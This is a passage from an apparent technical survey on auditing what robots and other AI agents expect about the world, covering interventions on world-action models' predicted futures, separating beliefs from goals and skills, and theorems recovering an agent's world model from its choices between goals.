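c = exp(−α · d(o, ô))

where d is the distance between the real and predicted observations in the model's compressed representation, and α sets the scale. The score helped to distinguish successful attempts from failures, with an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

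Those figures cover only tasks in which successes had the higher average score. On some others, such as turning on a tap, failures scored higher. Ruan and colleagues found that the robot often got stuck in these cases and the model correctly predicted that almost nothing would move, which they call background collapse. Predictions about the mug can likewise be accurate because the robot never touches the tray.

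Qiao and colleagues found a large mismatch between a world-action model's predicted videos and its actions. As they trained the model on demonstrations, the share of its predicted videos that ended in success rose from 18% to 50%. When they passed the model's actions to a separate predictor, Ctrl-World, only 6–13% of the videos it generated ended in success.

Both sides of this comparison are predictions, and Ctrl-World may have underestimated the model's success rate. On a real robot, the model succeeded in 43.4% of attempts on average across four tasks, although the version and starting positions may have differed from those in the other test. The researchers still used the mismatch to improve the model. They trained it to choose actions whose results, as predicted by Ctrl-World, matched its own video and a picture of the goal, and its success rate on the real robot rose to 75.1%.

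None of these comparisons can establish that the prediction caused the action. The same network produces both from the same camera image, which could be the only reason they agree. In terms of Pearl's levels, agreement is an association, so the auditor needs an intervention to test for causation.

### Changing the predicted future while the image stays the same

The tester lets the network produce its prediction, changes that prediction but not the current image or the instruction, and checks whether the action changes. If the robot speeds up when the tester replaces a prediction that the mug will fall with one that it will stay upright, the robot's speed depends on the prediction.

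In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on two kinds of world-action model in which the action part can read the predicted future. They mixed noise into the network's compressed future frames or swapped the order of those frames, leaving the current frame unchanged.

Even at the strongest noise setting, where half of each frame was noise, actions changed by less than 1% and success rates barely changed. Swapping the frames had more effect, changing actions by about 2.3% and reducing success by 6–11% on familiar tasks. When the experimenters had also altered things like the camera angle or lighting, actions changed by 13–14% and success fell by 24–32%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the actions depend mainly on how the predicted future is organised in time, and much less on its exact content.

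The effect of the swap shows that the prediction influences what the robot does. It is less clear that the robot uses the particular facts an auditor cares about. Noise and reversal both disrupt the whole predicted future, and a reversed future is also unlike anything the network normally produces, so some of the change could be a reaction to a strange input. To test beliefs about the mug, an auditor would have to replace one plausible future with another that differs only in what happens to the mug.

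Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, found that actions may not need the finished video. Many of these models create a video by starting with random noise and removing it over several passes. Zhou and colleagues first compared two matched models, only one of which could use the developing prediction of the future to choose actions. Both did about equally well on familiar tasks (97.75% and 96.85%), but on altered scenes the model that could use the prediction succeeded 67.72% of the time, compared with 53.75% for the other.

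They then stopped the video part after the first of its ten passes, when its input for the future was still pure noise, and the robot kept almost all of the benefit. Across four tests, the other nine passes changed the success rate by between −1.62 and +1.8 points at best. The action part must be using something the network computes in the first pass, before there is any picture. That could still be a prediction, but the robot barely needed the finished video that a person would watch.

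How much the action depends on the prediction can also vary during a task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials on a real robot. When they stopped the action part from reading the predicted future, a larger share of the failures occurred while the robot was searching for or approaching an object. They also disturbed different parts of the predicted future and found that grasping and placing were most sensitive to changes in the immediate future. A result obtained as the robot reaches for the tray may therefore not apply while it is pulling.

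### Which designs allow this test from outside

Whether a tester can change the prediction without opening up the network depends on how the system passes it on.

| Design | How the prediction affects the action | What the tester has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | It ranks the candidate actions | The predictions sent to the scoring step |
| Video first, then action | A second module works out the action from the predicted images | The images sent to that module |
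| Joint generation | The action part reads the future as it develops | The unfinished future inside the network |
| Action first, then video | It doesn't | Nothing, as no change could affect the action |
| Future dropped when the robot runs | Only through earlier training | Nothing, as there is no predicted future |

A system with two modules is the easiest to test. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes a design in which a video model generates an image of a subgoal, and a separate module uses that image and the current observation to choose actions. A tester who can intercept the image can replace it with one in which the mug has fallen. This is still an input-level intervention, because the image is an input to the second module, but it isn't possible on a fully sealed robot.

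Testing a joint model usually requires access to its internals, as in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. *Long-WAM* (2026) also generates its video before its actions, but the action part uses a predicted future that is still mostly noise. The system never turns that prediction into a picture, so an outside tester has no image to intercept.

An auditor needs to know which parts of a system can read which others, and may have to ask the developer, because the name of a design is not always a reliable guide. For example, Ruan and colleagues list FastWAM as a joint-prediction model, while Tang and colleagues classify it as one that predicts video and actions separately. The version that Zhou and colleagues tested leaves out the prediction of the future when the robot runs.

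If a robot is sealed but displays its predictions, the auditor can still edit the camera image and watch both the predicted video and the arm. If erasing the mug removes a predicted fall from the video but the arm pulls at the same speed, that is good evidence that the predicted fall didn't set the speed. If the video and the speed both change, the auditor can't tell whether the prediction set the speed, because the image could have affected each of them separately.

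## Agents that only output actions: telling beliefs from goals and skill

Many robots don't produce predicted video that an auditor could inspect. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Any expectations it has about mugs and trays show only in how the arm moves.

An action depends on the agent's beliefs, goals, memory and skill together, and the auditor sees only the action. Even after a clean edit, a slow pull alone doesn't show whether the robot expects the mug to fall, because it might be pulling slowly after remembering a spill a minute ago. This makes the third premise, that an auditor can read an agent's expectations from its actions, harder to establish than the second.

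### Two explanations of the same reach

Suppose someone asks a robot for a mug. Two mugs are within reach, and the robot goes for mug A. If it chooses whatever has the highest expected value, it multiplies its chance of grasping each mug by how much it values having that mug. Two quite different robots would then make the same choice:

| | Chance of grasping A | Value of A | Expected value of A | Chance of grasping B | Value of B | Expected value of B |
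|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Robot 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Robot 1 expects A to be easier to hold, while Robot 2 expects no difference but likes A more. Offering a bonus for B doesn't tell them apart. If the auditor makes B worth k times as much, both robots switch to B once 0.6k is greater than 0.9, so when k is above 1.5.

Economists know a general form of this problem. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that if a person maximises expected utility, any belief can fit their choices, given a suitable utility function. In the mug example, an observer can pick any chance p′ above zero and set the value to 0.9/p′. A robot that gave itself only a 0.3 chance of grasping A, but valued A at 3, would also reach for it.

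The usual solution is to assume that a payoff is worth the same to a person whatever state the world is in. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), choices reveal beliefs only under this assumption. For example, a bet on a house fire reveals how likely someone thinks a fire is only if 100 euros would be worth as much to them after the fire as without it, which is often false in insurance.

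An auditor can often set a robot's goal by instruction, which is much harder to do with a person. Suppose the instruction fixes the value of the requested mug at 1, and the robot can also call someone to fetch the mug, an option worth 0.75 to it. When the auditor asks for mug A, reaching for it has an expected value of 0.9 for robot 1, so it reaches. For robot 2 the expected value is only 0.6, so it calls for help. Both call for help when the auditor asks for B. A robot that reaches for A but calls for help with B therefore appears to expect A to be easier to grasp. The auditor doesn't need to know the value of calling for help, as long as it is the same in both tests.

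The test works only if the instruction replaces the robot's own preferences. If robot 2 still values A at 1.5 when someone asks for it, its expected value is 0.9 again and it behaves exactly like robot 1. The auditor could check for this with two mugs of the same shape and weight but different colours. If the robot still reaches for one and calls for help with the other, a preference is the more likely explanation. Choices between many goals can in principle reveal much more, including transition probabilities.

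### DeepMind's experiments on what drives an action

Déletang and colleagues describe the basic method for testing such agents from outside. In their simulator, the analyst can change the state of the world, force an action or draw new random numbers, then let the agent continue.

The analyst also writes a small causal model. For the T-shaped maze from the first section, the model's variables are the floor, the position of the pill, the arm the agent chooses and an unseen factor that links floor and pill. The analyst draws arrows from each variable to those it might affect, estimates the probabilities from 1,000 runs, and calculates what should happen under an intervention. The analyst does all this without looking inside the network or knowing how it was trained.

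In that maze, moving the pill reduced agent A to chance but made no difference to agent B. The experimenters also ran the opposite test, setting the floor and watching which arm the agents chose. Agent A went one way on grass with probability 0.996 and the other way on sand with probability 0.987. Agent B's figures were 0.515 and 0.497, so the floor had almost no effect on its choice.

Another maze tested where an agent keeps its memory. A patch of grass or sand at the start showed which way to turn at the far end of a wide corridor. The agent could see only one tile around itself, so the patch was out of sight when the agent had to turn. Two agents, one with a memory layer and one without, nearly always finished at the correct end.

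The experimenters suspected that the agent without memory was walking along one wall or the other and using its position as a reminder. They let each agent see the patch, then pushed the agent to the opposite wall when it was near the end of the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability fell from 0.990 to 0.107 after one kind of patch and from 0.977 to 0.004 after the other, so it had been using its position to store the information.

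In the test with the erased mug, a robot that saw the mug a moment earlier may keep pulling slowly, either because it remembers the mug or because its arm is already in the position it uses for loaded trays. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that mugs make no difference to the robot. To avoid this, the auditor has to erase the mug from the whole history and start the arm from the same position in both runs.

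A third experiment shows that a clear causal result can leave it unclear whether an agent acts on a belief or a goal. A reward lies behind a door, and the agent needs a key if the door is closed. One agent picked up the key with probability 0.998 when the door was closed and 0.513 when it was open. The other picked it up almost every time, with probability 0.998 when the door was closed and 0.996 when it was open. The second agent may believe that every door is locked, but it could equally treat the key as something worth having. It had trained only with closed doors, where either would lead to the same behaviour. Déletang and colleagues conclude only that the state of the door doesn't affect whether this agent collects the key.

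### Depending on a feature and having a belief

These results support only the claim that the agent's action depends on a particular feature. Attributing a belief to the agent takes more evidence, because a belief is about something being true or false.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition that refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false. To apply this to a mug with a lid, the auditor needs three runs:

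1. Show the robot an open mug full of coffee. It pulls the tray slowly.
2. Show it an open, empty mug. It pulls fast.
3. Show it a mug with a lid on. If it pulls slowly, it is acting as it does when it can see coffee.

On this definition, the robot believes the mug with the lid is full. If the auditor had only compared mugs with and without lids, the result would have shown that lids affect the robot's speed, but not whether the robot believes anything about coffee.

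The definition also rules out saying that agent A in the maze believes the pill is on the left whenever it sees a certain floor. Moving the pill hardly changed agent A's choice, even though agent B could evidently detect where the pill was. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which uses a closely related definition, notes that if an agent responds the same way whether a proposition is true or false, we can't identify from its behaviour what it believes about that proposition. Agent A's choice depends on the floor, and the experiment gives no grounds for attributing to the agent any belief about the pill.

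Since the definition works by comparing actions, it can still attribute a belief that the robot doesn't have. A robot that slows down for full mugs because they spill, and for lids because they rattle, would pass all three runs. Comparing more kinds of behaviour makes such a coincidence less likely. If the robot also keeps mugs with lids level and steers them away from laptops, as it does with open mugs of coffee, the attribution is much better supported.

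### Atari agents and misleading signs of attention

Similar tests have been tried on agents that play Atari games. Many researchers had been explaining these agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reports 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

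In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good agent opens a tunnel and sends the ball through it. The map lights up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the scene. The bright area didn't reliably follow the tunnel, so its brightness must have depended partly on the tunnel's position on the screen.

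They made these changes in the game itself and let the game draw the new picture, which avoids the screens that painting over pixels can produce but the game would never show. However, editing the game can change too much. For instance, moving the player's character to test one thing also changes its distance from every enemy. They call this a fat-hand intervention.

Their most informative test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score, which is an odd thing for a player to watch. The experimenters reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. Each change reduced the points the agent actually earned by a different amount, but the saliency maps stayed much the same. So the agent's play depended on the display, and the maps gave little indication of how much. One hypothesis was that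 the agent used the score to look up its next move, which could work because the game always runs the same way. The score would then be an external memory, like the wall in DeepMind's corridor.

In another test, they moved enemies closer to the player and found no clear change in how strongly the map highlighted the enemies. This is evidence against reading the map as a sign that the agent watches nearby enemies. It doesn't show that the agent fails to avoid them, because the test measured the map, not the agent's moves.

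### Separating a missing belief from a missing skill

An agent may do worse after an edit because it lacks the skill that the new situation requires. Déletang and colleagues tested an agent trained only with rewards in the southern part of a room. It collected rewards there with probability 0.986, but rewards in the north with probability 0.230. It might not have recognised the reward in the north, or might not have learned how to walk there.

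One way to deal with this is to make the task easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) did so by altering the memory of Atari games while they ran. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. The researchers froze the opponent while the ball was travelling towards the agent, which left the ball in full view and no harder to return. Earlier work had found that agents did worse when the opponent changed its behaviour, because they had been using its paddle to estimate where the ball was. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so they would not have revealed this.

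The researchers checked that their changes simplified the games by having about 130 people play 15 games and one variation of each. The players improved on 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents that work from the screen image, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. This is convincing for Pong, because the change targets one specific cue. A general drop in score is weaker evidence. A network that has never seen a road full of parked cars may fail to cross it because the picture is unfamiliar, regardless of what it has learned about moving cars. Colour changes barely affected agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels, but many gameplay changes still did, so at least some of the failures are not explained by an unfamiliar picture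 alone.

An auditor can also measure skill directly. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, describe a program that gives an agent sequences of instructions to carry out in a simulator. The program varies the starting state to work out what conditions each action requires, and runs the action to learn its effects. If a delivery robot has only ever carried blue crates, an auditor who relied on records of its past work might conclude that it can carry only blue ones, whereas the program would test it with another colour.

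This maps what the agent can do, which may differ from what it expects to be able to do. The map still helps us interpret other tests. If a robot can't pull a tray fast even when ordered to, its slow pull is no evidence of what it believes about the mug. The method has so far been limited to settings where the state is fully visible and actions always have the same effect, which excludes most kitchens.

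### Working back from actions to a mistaken model

A mistake can reveal more about an agent's beliefs than a success, if the observer knows what the agent was trying to do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inferring a reward function from expert demonstrations. This method typically assumes that the demonstrator knows how the world works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead assumed that the goal was known and inferred the person's mistaken model of the world.

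Their method treats a person as choosing each action a in state s with a probability that rises with its expected long-term value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = E_{s′ ~ T(· | s, a)} [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Q is the value of the action, R is the known reward, V is the value of the state that follows, and γ discounts later rewards. T gives the transition probabilities that the person assumes, which may be quite different from the real ones. The program searches for the T that makes the observed actions most likely.

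In one test, a simulated user steered a point towards a target. The arrow keys changed the point's acceleration, but the user acted as though they set its velocity and there were no inertia, so the point kept overshooting and circling the target. The method correctly recovered this mistaken model from the user's failed attempts.

Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to infer its beliefs. If the data cover only one task, almost any behavior fits a model in which every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by using several tasks with different targets, since no single model can send the same action to all of them at once. They also found that the right model was usually too difficult to learn when the rewards were unknown. In their simulations, a related method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

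They then tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and the model that best explained their key presses was a slower version of the game with weaker forces. The researchers used this model to build an assistant that worked out what a player expected each key press to do, then chose the action that came closest to that effect in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully far more often.

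This shows that the inferred model is useful, but it doesn't show conclusively what the players believed. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as though it ran more slowly, and would benefit from the same assistance. The paper acknowledges that people may know the real dynamics but lack the mental resources to plan with them. The method is also limited to simple models, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks.

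Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried to infer an agent's beliefs together with the penalties for its actions. Their simulated animal could walk between two boxes where food appeared and disappeared, and press a button to open one. Coloured lights gave an unreliable hint about whether a box held food. The animal had wrong beliefs about how often food came and went, and each walk or button press carried a penalty that the program wasn't given.

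In a task like this, beliefs and costs affect behaviour in partly different ways. The cost of pressing the button stays the same, while the animal's belief that there is food in a box changes with the lights and with the time since it last looked. From 5,000 time steps, the program recovered both fairly well, but its errors took the same form as the mug problem. It appears to have overestimated how often the animal expected food to appear and underestimated how often the animal expected it to vanish, and a higher estimated cost for pressing the button made up the difference. When Wu and colleagues ran a new animal with the estimated values, it divided its time and spaced its button presses much as the original had. Matching behaviour was therefore not enough to expose the errors, which they expect more data to reduce.

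### If the agent doesn't choose well

Both methods assume that the agent chooses nearly rationally, given its own model of the world. If it doesn't, they can mistake poor planning or habit for a false belief.

Suppose a fast pull is worth 10 to a robot if nothing spills and 0 if something does, while a slow pull never spills and is worth 7. If the robot estimates the chance of a spill as p, a fast pull is worth 10(1 − p) to it, so a perfectly rational robot that pulls slowly must believe p is above 0.3. Suppose instead that a robot whose choices are partly random pulls slowly 73% of the time. To estimate p, the observer needs to know how random the choices are, which Wu and colleagues represent with a temperature τ that divides the values in the formula above. The estimate is p = 0.4 if τ = 1, and p = 0.6 if τ = 3, which means the choices are more random.

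Habit can cause a larger error. A robot that learned by copying careful people may pull every tray slowly, whatever is on it. The program would fit this behavior best with p close to 1, and so report that the robot is nearly certain of a spill. The auditor can check for this error with an empty tray. With nothing to spill, a robot that chooses as the method assumes, with τ = 1, should pull fast about 95% of the time. If the robot being audited still pulls slowly, the auditor has reason to distrust the estimate for the loaded tray.

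An auditor's model could predict nearly everything a household robot does while being wrong about what the robot expects of mugs, if those expectations seldom change its actions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that watches simulated agents and predicts which of 24 places they are heading for. It has separate components for the agents' desires and their beliefs about which places are open. Removing the desires made its predictions much worse, but removing the beliefs made almost no difference because agents believed at most five places were closed in any episode. The informative tests are the uncommon ones in which competing explanations of the robot's behavior lead to different actions, such as a request for the mug that the robot may or may not expect to be able to grasp.

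## Recovering an agent's expectations from its choices between goals

When a robot pulls a tray slowly, the auditor can't tell whether it expects the mug to fall or just prefers gentle movement. Giving the robot different goals can help separate these explanations. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out how likely each action is to lead to each outcome by setting goals and recording the agent's choices. The observer doesn't need to look inside the agent, which may output only actions.

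In their study of Lunar Lander players, Reddy and colleagues also inferred a world model from actions and known goals. Richens and colleagues add a guarantee about how accurate the recovered model will be.

The result is the strongest theoretical support for the third premise, that an auditor can recover an agent's expectations from its actions. However, the result concerns the real transition probabilities, and an auditor wants to know the ones the robot assumes, which may be wrong.

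### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem assumes a simplified world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent can also get from any state to any other. This rules out irreversible changes such as breaking a china mug, so the mug in this section is plastic.

A simple goal specifies a state or action and whether it should occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can form chains, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and "or" can join several chains together. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot whose goal is either to repair a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to consider how likely each plan is to work, so its choice carries information about the world.

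The goal depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest chain. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible policy achieves it)

If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that this holds for every goal up to depth n. It makes no assumption about how the agent was trained or whether its preferences are rational in the economist's sense. The observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability p, with an error of at most

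|P̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or manages longer chains.

### How one choice reveals a probability

Let p be the probability that the mug stays upright when the robot pulls the tray fast. The auditor gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the red button, then make nine fast pulls, with the mug staying upright in at most k of them
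- press the blue button, then make nine fast pulls, with the mug staying upright in more than k of them

After each pull, the robot puts the mug back. It can't influence how the pulls turn out, because the goal specifies exactly what it must do. Its only decision is which button to press, and it does best by pressing the one for the more likely outcome. The buttons only make the choice visible, and the theorem allows any two actions in their place.

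The robot that reached for mug A could have done so because A was easier to grasp or because it liked A more. The choice here avoids that ambiguity because both options involve the same mug and the same pulls, and both count equally as success. If the robot cares only about achieving the goal, its choice depends only on which outcome it thinks is more likely.

The auditor repeats the question, increasing k each time. If p is 0.62, the mug stays upright in at most five of nine pulls with probability 0.47, and in at most six with probability 0.73. An optimal robot therefore presses blue up to k = 5 and switches to red at k = 6. The auditor's estimate is then six out of nine, or 0.67, which is 0.05 too high.

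Each pull adds two subgoals, one for getting into position and pulling and one for the result. Nine pulls and the button press make a goal of depth 19, for which the bound is 0.16 even if the robot is optimal. With 100 pulls and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound falls to about 0.05.

The bound is much less useful for rare events, and rare accidents are often what an auditor most wants to ask about. If the mug falls in only 1% of pulls, the possible error after 100 pulls is also about 0.01, so a robot could meet the condition and still treat a fall as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents need not learn such unlikely transitions at all.

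### A worked estimate from nine pulls

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, get a sharper estimate by changing the question. The robot now aims for exactly r successes if it presses red, or exactly r + 1 if it presses blue. With nine pulls and p = 0.62, the probabilities near the switch are:

| r | Exactly r upright (red) | Exactly r + 1 upright (blue) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
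| 4 | 0.148 | 0.241 | Blue |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.262 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.183 | Red |
| 7 | 0.183 | 0.075 | Red |

The switch to red comes at r = 6. To see what that implies about p, let m be the number of pulls. The probability of exactly r successes is

C(m, r) · p^r · (1 − p)^(m − r)

where C(m, r) counts the possible orders. Comparing this with the same expression for r + 1, most of the terms cancel, and red is at least as good as blue when

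p ≤ (r + 1) / (m + 1)

Pressing blue at r = 5 therefore implies that p is at least 6/10, and pressing red at r = 6 implies that it is at most 7/10. The estimate is the midpoint:

P̂ = (6 + 0.5) / (9 + 1) = 0.65

This is 0.03 too high. For an optimal robot the error can never exceed half the width of the interval, which is 0.05.

A less than perfect robot blurs the switching point. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot may press red at r = 5, because 0.241 is about 92% of 0.262. The estimate would then be 0.55. Lu and colleagues prove that for failure rates below one half, the error is at most

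|P̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ · p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

which comes to 0.09 in this example, compared with 0.17 for the older bound. The second term doesn't shrink as the number of pulls grows, however. Beyond roughly 260 pulls, the older bound becomes the tighter of the two.

"Exactly six of nine" is also an awkward goal, since the successes can come in 84 different orders. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler goals are enough. The robot chooses between a run of r successes and a run of s failures, so it compares p^r with (1 − p)^s. At p = 0.62, it should prefer two upright pulls in a row (0.384) to a single fall (0.380), but a single fall to three upright pulls (0.238). Those two choices place p between 0.618 and 0.682. For longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n.

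### Why one-step goals reveal so little

The theorem requires goals that extend over several steps, as all of these do. Suppose the auditor asks only for an immediate result, such as the mug moving by the next moment, and the robot can either pull or wait. If it pulls, the auditor learns only that pulling is at least as likely to move the mug as waiting is. The probabilities could be 0.9 for pulling and 0.1 for waiting, or 0.3 and 0.2.

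Richens and colleagues prove that choosing different one-step goals would not help. Even if the observer knows what an optimal agent would do for every such goal, any given transition probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. This is because all actions might have the same effects. Every choice would then be optimal, so the agent's choices would be compatible with any probabilities the actions might share.

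An either-or goal does better, even with just one pull. Suppose the robot meets the goal if it presses red and the mug then stays upright, or if it presses blue and the mug then falls. Its choice shows whether p is above or below one half. The robot has to compare the two probabilities because its first action commits it to a later outcome.

Whether the theorem applies depends on the goals an agent can achieve, regardless of how the agent computes its next move. A network that outputs one motor command at a time could still meet the theorem's condition if it achieves long chains of goals. If it handles only immediate goals, the theorem gives an auditor no reason to expect its choices to reveal any probabilities.

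### An experiment with agents that broke the rules

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of training. The recovery program saw only the agents' choices between runs of successes and runs of failures. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

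| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so none met the theorem's condition with any δ below 1. The average error was still low for agents that did well on average, and it fell at about the rate the bound would suggest as agents became able to handle deeper goals. This matters because a real robot is also likely to fail completely on some goals.

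The experiment tested whether the program could recover an agent's explicit model without seeing it. Each agent was built with its own table of transition probabilities and planned with it, so the experiment provides less evidence about whether agents without an explicit model learn one anyway.

The errors in the table level off, which may be its most interesting feature for an auditor. For the least trained agents, asking about chains of 600 subgoals gave barely lower errors than asking about chains of 50, probably because these agents chose according to their own tables, which were wrong after so little training. Longer goals would then reveal the agent's table more precisely, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they measured the recovered model's distance from the real world rather than from the agent's own table.

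### Recovering a false expectation

Suppose the mug stays upright in 62% of fast pulls, but the robot expects 85%. In the test with nine pulls, the robot keeps pressing blue until r = 8, so the auditor's estimate is 8.5/10, or 0.85. This matches the robot's expectation but is 0.23 above the true rate.

The original theorem covers this robot only if the failure rate is very high. At r = 7, the robot aims for exactly eight upright pulls, which happen with probability 0.075, when it could have aimed for seven, which happen with probability 0.183. Its chance of success is 59% below the best possible. An agent with a low failure rate on these goals can't be far wrong about p, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest for the agents whose mistakes an auditor is trying to find.

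Richens and colleagues show how to change the assumption. Instead of requiring the agent to do well in the real world, the observer assumes that it does well according to its own world model M:

P_M(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P_M(best possible policy achieves it)

The same calculation then recovers M, with the same bound on the error. The robot that expects 85% satisfies this condition perfectly.

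The observer needs to know only which action the agent picks, and the agent may plan imperfectly. Economists usually assume more when they infer beliefs from choices. Savage's theorem, for example, requires a person to rank all the available actions and obey strict rules of rationality.

The new assumption is harder to check, though, because an auditor can measure how often a robot succeeds in the real world but not how often it would succeed in the world it imagines. The same button presses could come from a robot that prefers blue or from one that interprets "exactly eight" as "at least eight".

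Swapping the buttons would reveal a preference for blue. The auditor could also ask about the same probability in another way. A robot that expects the mug to stay upright 85% of the time should prefer eleven upright pulls in a row (0.167) to a single fall (0.150), but not twelve (0.142). A robot that expects 62% should prefer two upright pulls in a row to a single fall, but not three. If both kinds of question give 0.85, a shared misunderstanding is less likely, and the auditor has better grounds for attributing that expectation to the robot.

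### Certifying one transition at a time

Because an agent may know some parts of its world well and others badly, Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time. From the agent's choices, their program calculates the range in which p must lie if the agent's failure rate on these goals is no higher than δ. If the true value lies in that range and the agent switched buttons at some point, the program certifies the transition.

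To run this check, the auditor needs the true value or a good approximation of it. Lu and colleagues suggest getting this from simulators, recorded data or direct measurement. Estimating the agent's expectation requires only its choices, but without the check, the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

They tested the program on agents in a grid world with 20 states. These are the shares of sampled transitions that passed:

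| Allowed failure rate | 25 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

The strictest guarantees therefore cover only a small part of what the agent might do. Certified transitions had much smaller errors than uncertified ones, but this is almost automatic because the program had already used the true values to remove estimates that were far off.

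In a second, more informative experiment, Lu and colleagues used a maze of 625 cells. They put a key and a door where the transitions had passed, and a pen and paper where the transitions had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but when its task was to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. The certificate helped predict where the agent's plans would work.

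The results of another test, based on an Atari game, are hard to reconcile with the theorem. At the strictest setting, the reported average error rises from 0.028 with 10 tries to 0.053 with 100, where the bound would allow less than 0.01.

Certification can confirm that a robot's expectation is accurate, but not that it is false. The robot that expects 85% would fail the check, and so would a robot that expects 62% but plans badly. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail because they can't tell these cases apart.

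They also analyse what happens when an observer tries to explain an agent's poor performance by looking for a world model in which the agent would be doing well. Any such model must differ from the real world by at least a certain amount. The model may be what the agent actually expects, as with the robot that expects 85%. But if the robot performs poorly because it plans badly, the observer will wrongly attribute a mistake about mugs to it. Telling these two cases apart again requires assuming that the robot acts consistently with its own model.

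### No imperfect agent does well at every goal

The bound of Richens and colleagues seems to give a strong guarantee even for agents that often fail. For any fixed failure rate below 1, the error in the recovered world model approaches zero as the goals get deeper. An auditor could therefore recover an almost perfect world model from an agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate, provided the agent kept up that rate on deep enough goals.

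Lu and colleagues prove that it can't, at least if it always makes the same choice in the same situation and has no memory. Take a goal on which the agent does 5% worse than the best policy. Now ask it to achieve that goal again and again, returning to the start each time. After N repetitions, its success relative to the best policy is at most

0.95^N

which drops below one half at 14 repetitions and below one tenth at 45. However small the original shortfall, some chain is long enough to push the agent past any failure rate below 1.

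Despite this result, the theorem still holds at whatever depth an agent can manage. Its proof also needs the agent to do well only on a small family of either-or goals, which may not include a goal that exposes the agent's weakness. But the result does rule out making the estimate as accurate as one likes by asking an imperfect agent about ever longer goals. An auditor therefore has to find out how deep the robot's competence goes on the goals used in the test.

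### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows what state it is in. Many robots meet neither assumption. Cifuentes drops both, but each change requires its own conditions.

If the agent randomises its choices, the observer looks at which button it presses more often. The failure rate must now be below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin over every either-or goal succeeds half of the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices reveal nothing about what it expects. The guarantee also gets weaker. With 100 pulls, a failure rate of 0.1 and p = 0.62, the error can be as large as 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

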